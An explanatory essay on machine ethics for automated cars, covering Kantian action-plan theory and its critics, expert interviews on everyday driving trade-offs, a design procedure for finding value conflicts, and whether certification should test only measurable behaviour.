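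Software that responds to people's reasons also needs limits. The supervising layer designed by Suryana and colleagues uses predefined thresholds to decide when to prompt a new plan, so somebody has to choose how badly a trajectory may fit the cyclist's reasons before the car must replan.

### Rational belief and respect for persons

McDonald doubts that a machine could apply the three principles. It would need some conception of belief and rationality to judge what an agent can rationally believe. It would also have to imagine a world in which every ambulance follows the same plan to apply the siren test. In 2022, he thought that even the most sophisticated AI systems faltered on such notions.

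McDonald's second objection is that the theory leaves out Kant's rule against treating a person as a mere means. Object recognition might one day identify humans without error, but philosophers disagree about what makes someone a person, and McDonald thinks it takes moral insight to tell when someone is being used wrongly. He doubts that facts and values can be cleanly separated in concepts like these.

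McDonald illustrates the gap with a society in which everyone has an automated car and has agreed to its terms. If a crash seems inevitable, the car may veer towards a pedestrian, or towards a group smaller than the number of people on board. In his view, this policy passes all three tests because everyone could follow it, it saves the larger number, and everyone has consented. He still considers it wrong because it treats bystanders merely as a means of saving the people in the car.

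The example is open to challenge. Consent counts in the theory only if people had a realistic alternative, which they may not have where everyone travels this way. The car also may not be using the bystander, because its occupants would survive just as well if the pavement were empty. A car that steered into her to cushion its impact would be using her. Many people would condemn both policies, but they might need a different reason for each. People could agree on every physical detail of the case and still dispute its moral description, which supports McDonald's broader point.

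Kim and colleagues have a good answer to the objection about rational belief. They treat the designer as the agent, so the test propositions need not appear in the car's rules. The designer works out in advance whether sirens would still be effective, and the ambulance follows whatever rule passes the test. It needs to recognise an emergency call but does not need a concept of rationality. The objection applies again if developers let software evaluate the propositions, which Kim and colleagues suggest as an option.

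Designers who are responsible for these judgements still have to work out how to make them. None of the three principles defines "person" or "mere means", and two designers with the same evidence may disagree about what it is rational to believe. Some judgements can also be made only once the car is on the road. For example, a rule to obey anyone with authority to direct traffic is useful only if the car can distinguish a police officer from a passer-by waving at a friend.

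In *Kantian deontology for AI*, Sanwoolu (2025) is more optimistic about machines. She accepts that AI lacks practical judgement, but argues that transformer models, the type of neural network behind current language models, have a functional equivalent. She says they can form maxims, or statements of what to do and why, that take morally relevant facts into account. If she is right, a car could identify relevant features that its designer had not listed, though someone would still have to check that it had identified the right ones.

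### What experts consider in everyday driving

Interviews by Suryana and colleagues give an idea of how many such judgements ordinary driving involves. They contacted 35 specialists, found through their own networks and referrals, and interviewed the 18 who agreed, 12 from academia and 6 from industry. They first asked open questions about what an automated car should consider when planning a manoeuvre. The researchers coded the answers independently, then settled their differences by discussion.

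One study found 13 categories of reasons. Some, such as emissions, can largely be settled by measurement. Others depend on how people interpret what a car does. One expert wanted cars to avoid actions that seem threatening, and another pointed out that expectations about who should yield vary between places.

The experts then watched a video of the double-yellow-line case. Safety was their main consideration throughout, usually alongside efficiency and comfort, and many were willing to set traffic law aside when it conflicted with other aims. They also disagreed about what the law was. One believed that British rules allow a driver to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph, while others thought overtaking was illegal.

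Enough data on both manoeuvres could settle part of the disagreement by showing whether following or passing is safer on a given road. Data would not resolve the dispute among the experts who agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether punctuality can justify crossing the lines.

Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. The car should act pragmatically when strictly obeying the law would defeat legitimate aims such as comfort or efficiency, provided safety is "fully maintained". Otherwise it should obey the law, with limited and justified exceptions.

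Deriving guidelines from interviews raises the is-ought problem, because an opinion held by 18 experts can still be wrong. The researchers would need a further premise, such as that experts' considered reasons are a reliable guide. Kim and colleagues cite research in which professional ethicists' judgements were as vulnerable to bias as other people's. "Fully maintained" also doesn't specify how much added risk is acceptable. If passing raises the risk by one in a billion, a strict reader would forbid it, while a lenient one would call the difference negligible.

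The sample is small, and most participants came from the Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom. The article also describes one expert inconsistently, first as thinking the car should pass and later as advocating strict rule-following. The study is better evidence of the range of reasons a designer should consider than of how to rank them.

### Designing for conflicts between values

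Developers can also look for such conflicts before a car reaches the road. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette et al., 2025) uses a definition from game theory, in which an agent faces a conflict when, given its beliefs, no available strategy clearly serves its goals better than the others.

Those beliefs may be wrong. In one of their examples, a car aims to save time and avoid making cyclists uncomfortable. It overtakes closely but cannot detect discomfort, so it does not recognise the conflict. Developers could improve its beliefs by adding sensors, restrict its behaviour by disabling close passes, or change its goals so that distance from cyclists matters more than travel time.

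To find conflicts like this, Rakow and colleagues suggest the following procedure:

1. Make cautious initial assumptions about what the people affected value.
2. Build a simple model of the car and those people, with goals, beliefs and possible actions for each.
3. Have a program search the model for situations in which the goals conflict.
4. Show these situations to the people concerned and ask what they think.
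5. Revise the model and repeat.

Cyclists might explain that spray from a wet road bothers them as much as a narrow gap. The developers could then record road surface and spray as well as distance. This would make part of a vague duty of courtesy measurable, though someone would still have to decide how much spray is too much. The procedure is a proposal illustrated with examples, and the article reports no trial with cyclists.

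Rakow and colleagues also propose specifying where a car may make value judgements on its own. In a motorway example, it may trade off emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow, none of which ranks above the others. The driver has accepted up to 20 per cent more travel time, so the car may add up to 10 minutes to a 50-minute journey. If it predicts with 85 per cent confidence that it will exceed this limit, it asks the driver. AIhub adds that priorities can change with the trip, since punctuality may matter more than fuel on the way to an important meeting and less on a leisure trip.

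This gives the passenger a say, but emissions and congestion mostly affect people outside the car, who do not set the 20 per cent. The proposal also does not specify how often a car may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned. One suggested criterion is that the car should put the environment above driving efficiency for more than half the distance travelled. On a 40-kilometre trip, a car could meet this criterion by prioritising the environment for 25 kilometres of open motorway, then ignore it in town, where more people breathe its exhaust. Rakow and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to define moral failure for such a car.

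### Whether certification should cover only measurable behaviour

An approval authority could avoid many of these arguments by testing only what instruments can record. Two assessors with the same log would then reach the same verdict, and a manufacturer would know in advance what its car had to do. The authority would still make value judgements, but publicly and only once, when it set each limit. Assessors would not have to decide whether a car seemed considerate, and the authority would not need to know how the software works.

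This approach can cover more than collisions. The UN limits how hard a lane change may make another driver brake, which turns a judgement about consideration into a number that engineers can check on a test track.

The main objection is that authorities may measure what is convenient and overlook the rest. The opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo's robotaxis had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Crash statistics do not include cars that block bike lanes or obstruct ambulances. In July 2026, NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency responders.

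Tsipursky wants federal tests to include situations in which ordinary rules no longer apply, such as a police officer waving traffic through against the signal. Manufacturers would have to show what the car does when its confidence drops, and what a remote operator may authorise. Assessors could observe or log nearly all of this, so his complaint is that the list of measurements is too short.

A deeper objection is that, under the theory of action plans, whether an action is ethical depends partly on the reasons for it. Suppose two cars are tested in a city that fines manufacturers when their cars fail to give way to pedestrians. One car is programmed to give way to anyone on a crossing, and the other to do so only in cities with such fines. Both give way to every pedestrian in the test and their logs are identical, but the second car's rule protects pedestrians only to save the manufacturer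 money.

A defender of behavioural testing can reply that tests in enough places would expose the second car, and that a difference in reasons injures no one if it never affects behaviour. This reply is strong for collisions and yielding but weaker for consent, because the log can be the same whether or not a cyclist agreed to a risk. To check requirements such as consent, an authority would have to examine the manufacturer's rules and its justification for them. The table lists what a test of each requirement would need.

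| Requirement | Physical facts | Social facts | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | Positions, speeds, sizes, braking ability | How quickly other people usually react | What chance of a collision is tolerable |
| Yielding | Who would arrive first, and how hard others would have to brake | Who has priority, and who intends to go | How far a car may slow someone who has priority |
| Courtesy | Clearance, speed, noise, spray | What local road users expect and find threatening | Which expectations deserve respect, and at what cost in delay |
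| Consent | Which risks the car imposes on whom | What each person understood, agreed to and could have refused | What counts as a realistic alternative, and which risks consent can justify |
| Fairness | Each person's risk and delay | Who already bears more than others, and who benefits | Whether to limit the total, the largest share or the inequality |
| Respect for persons | What the manoeuvre does to each person | The designer's reasons for the rule | Who counts as a person, and when using someone is wrong |
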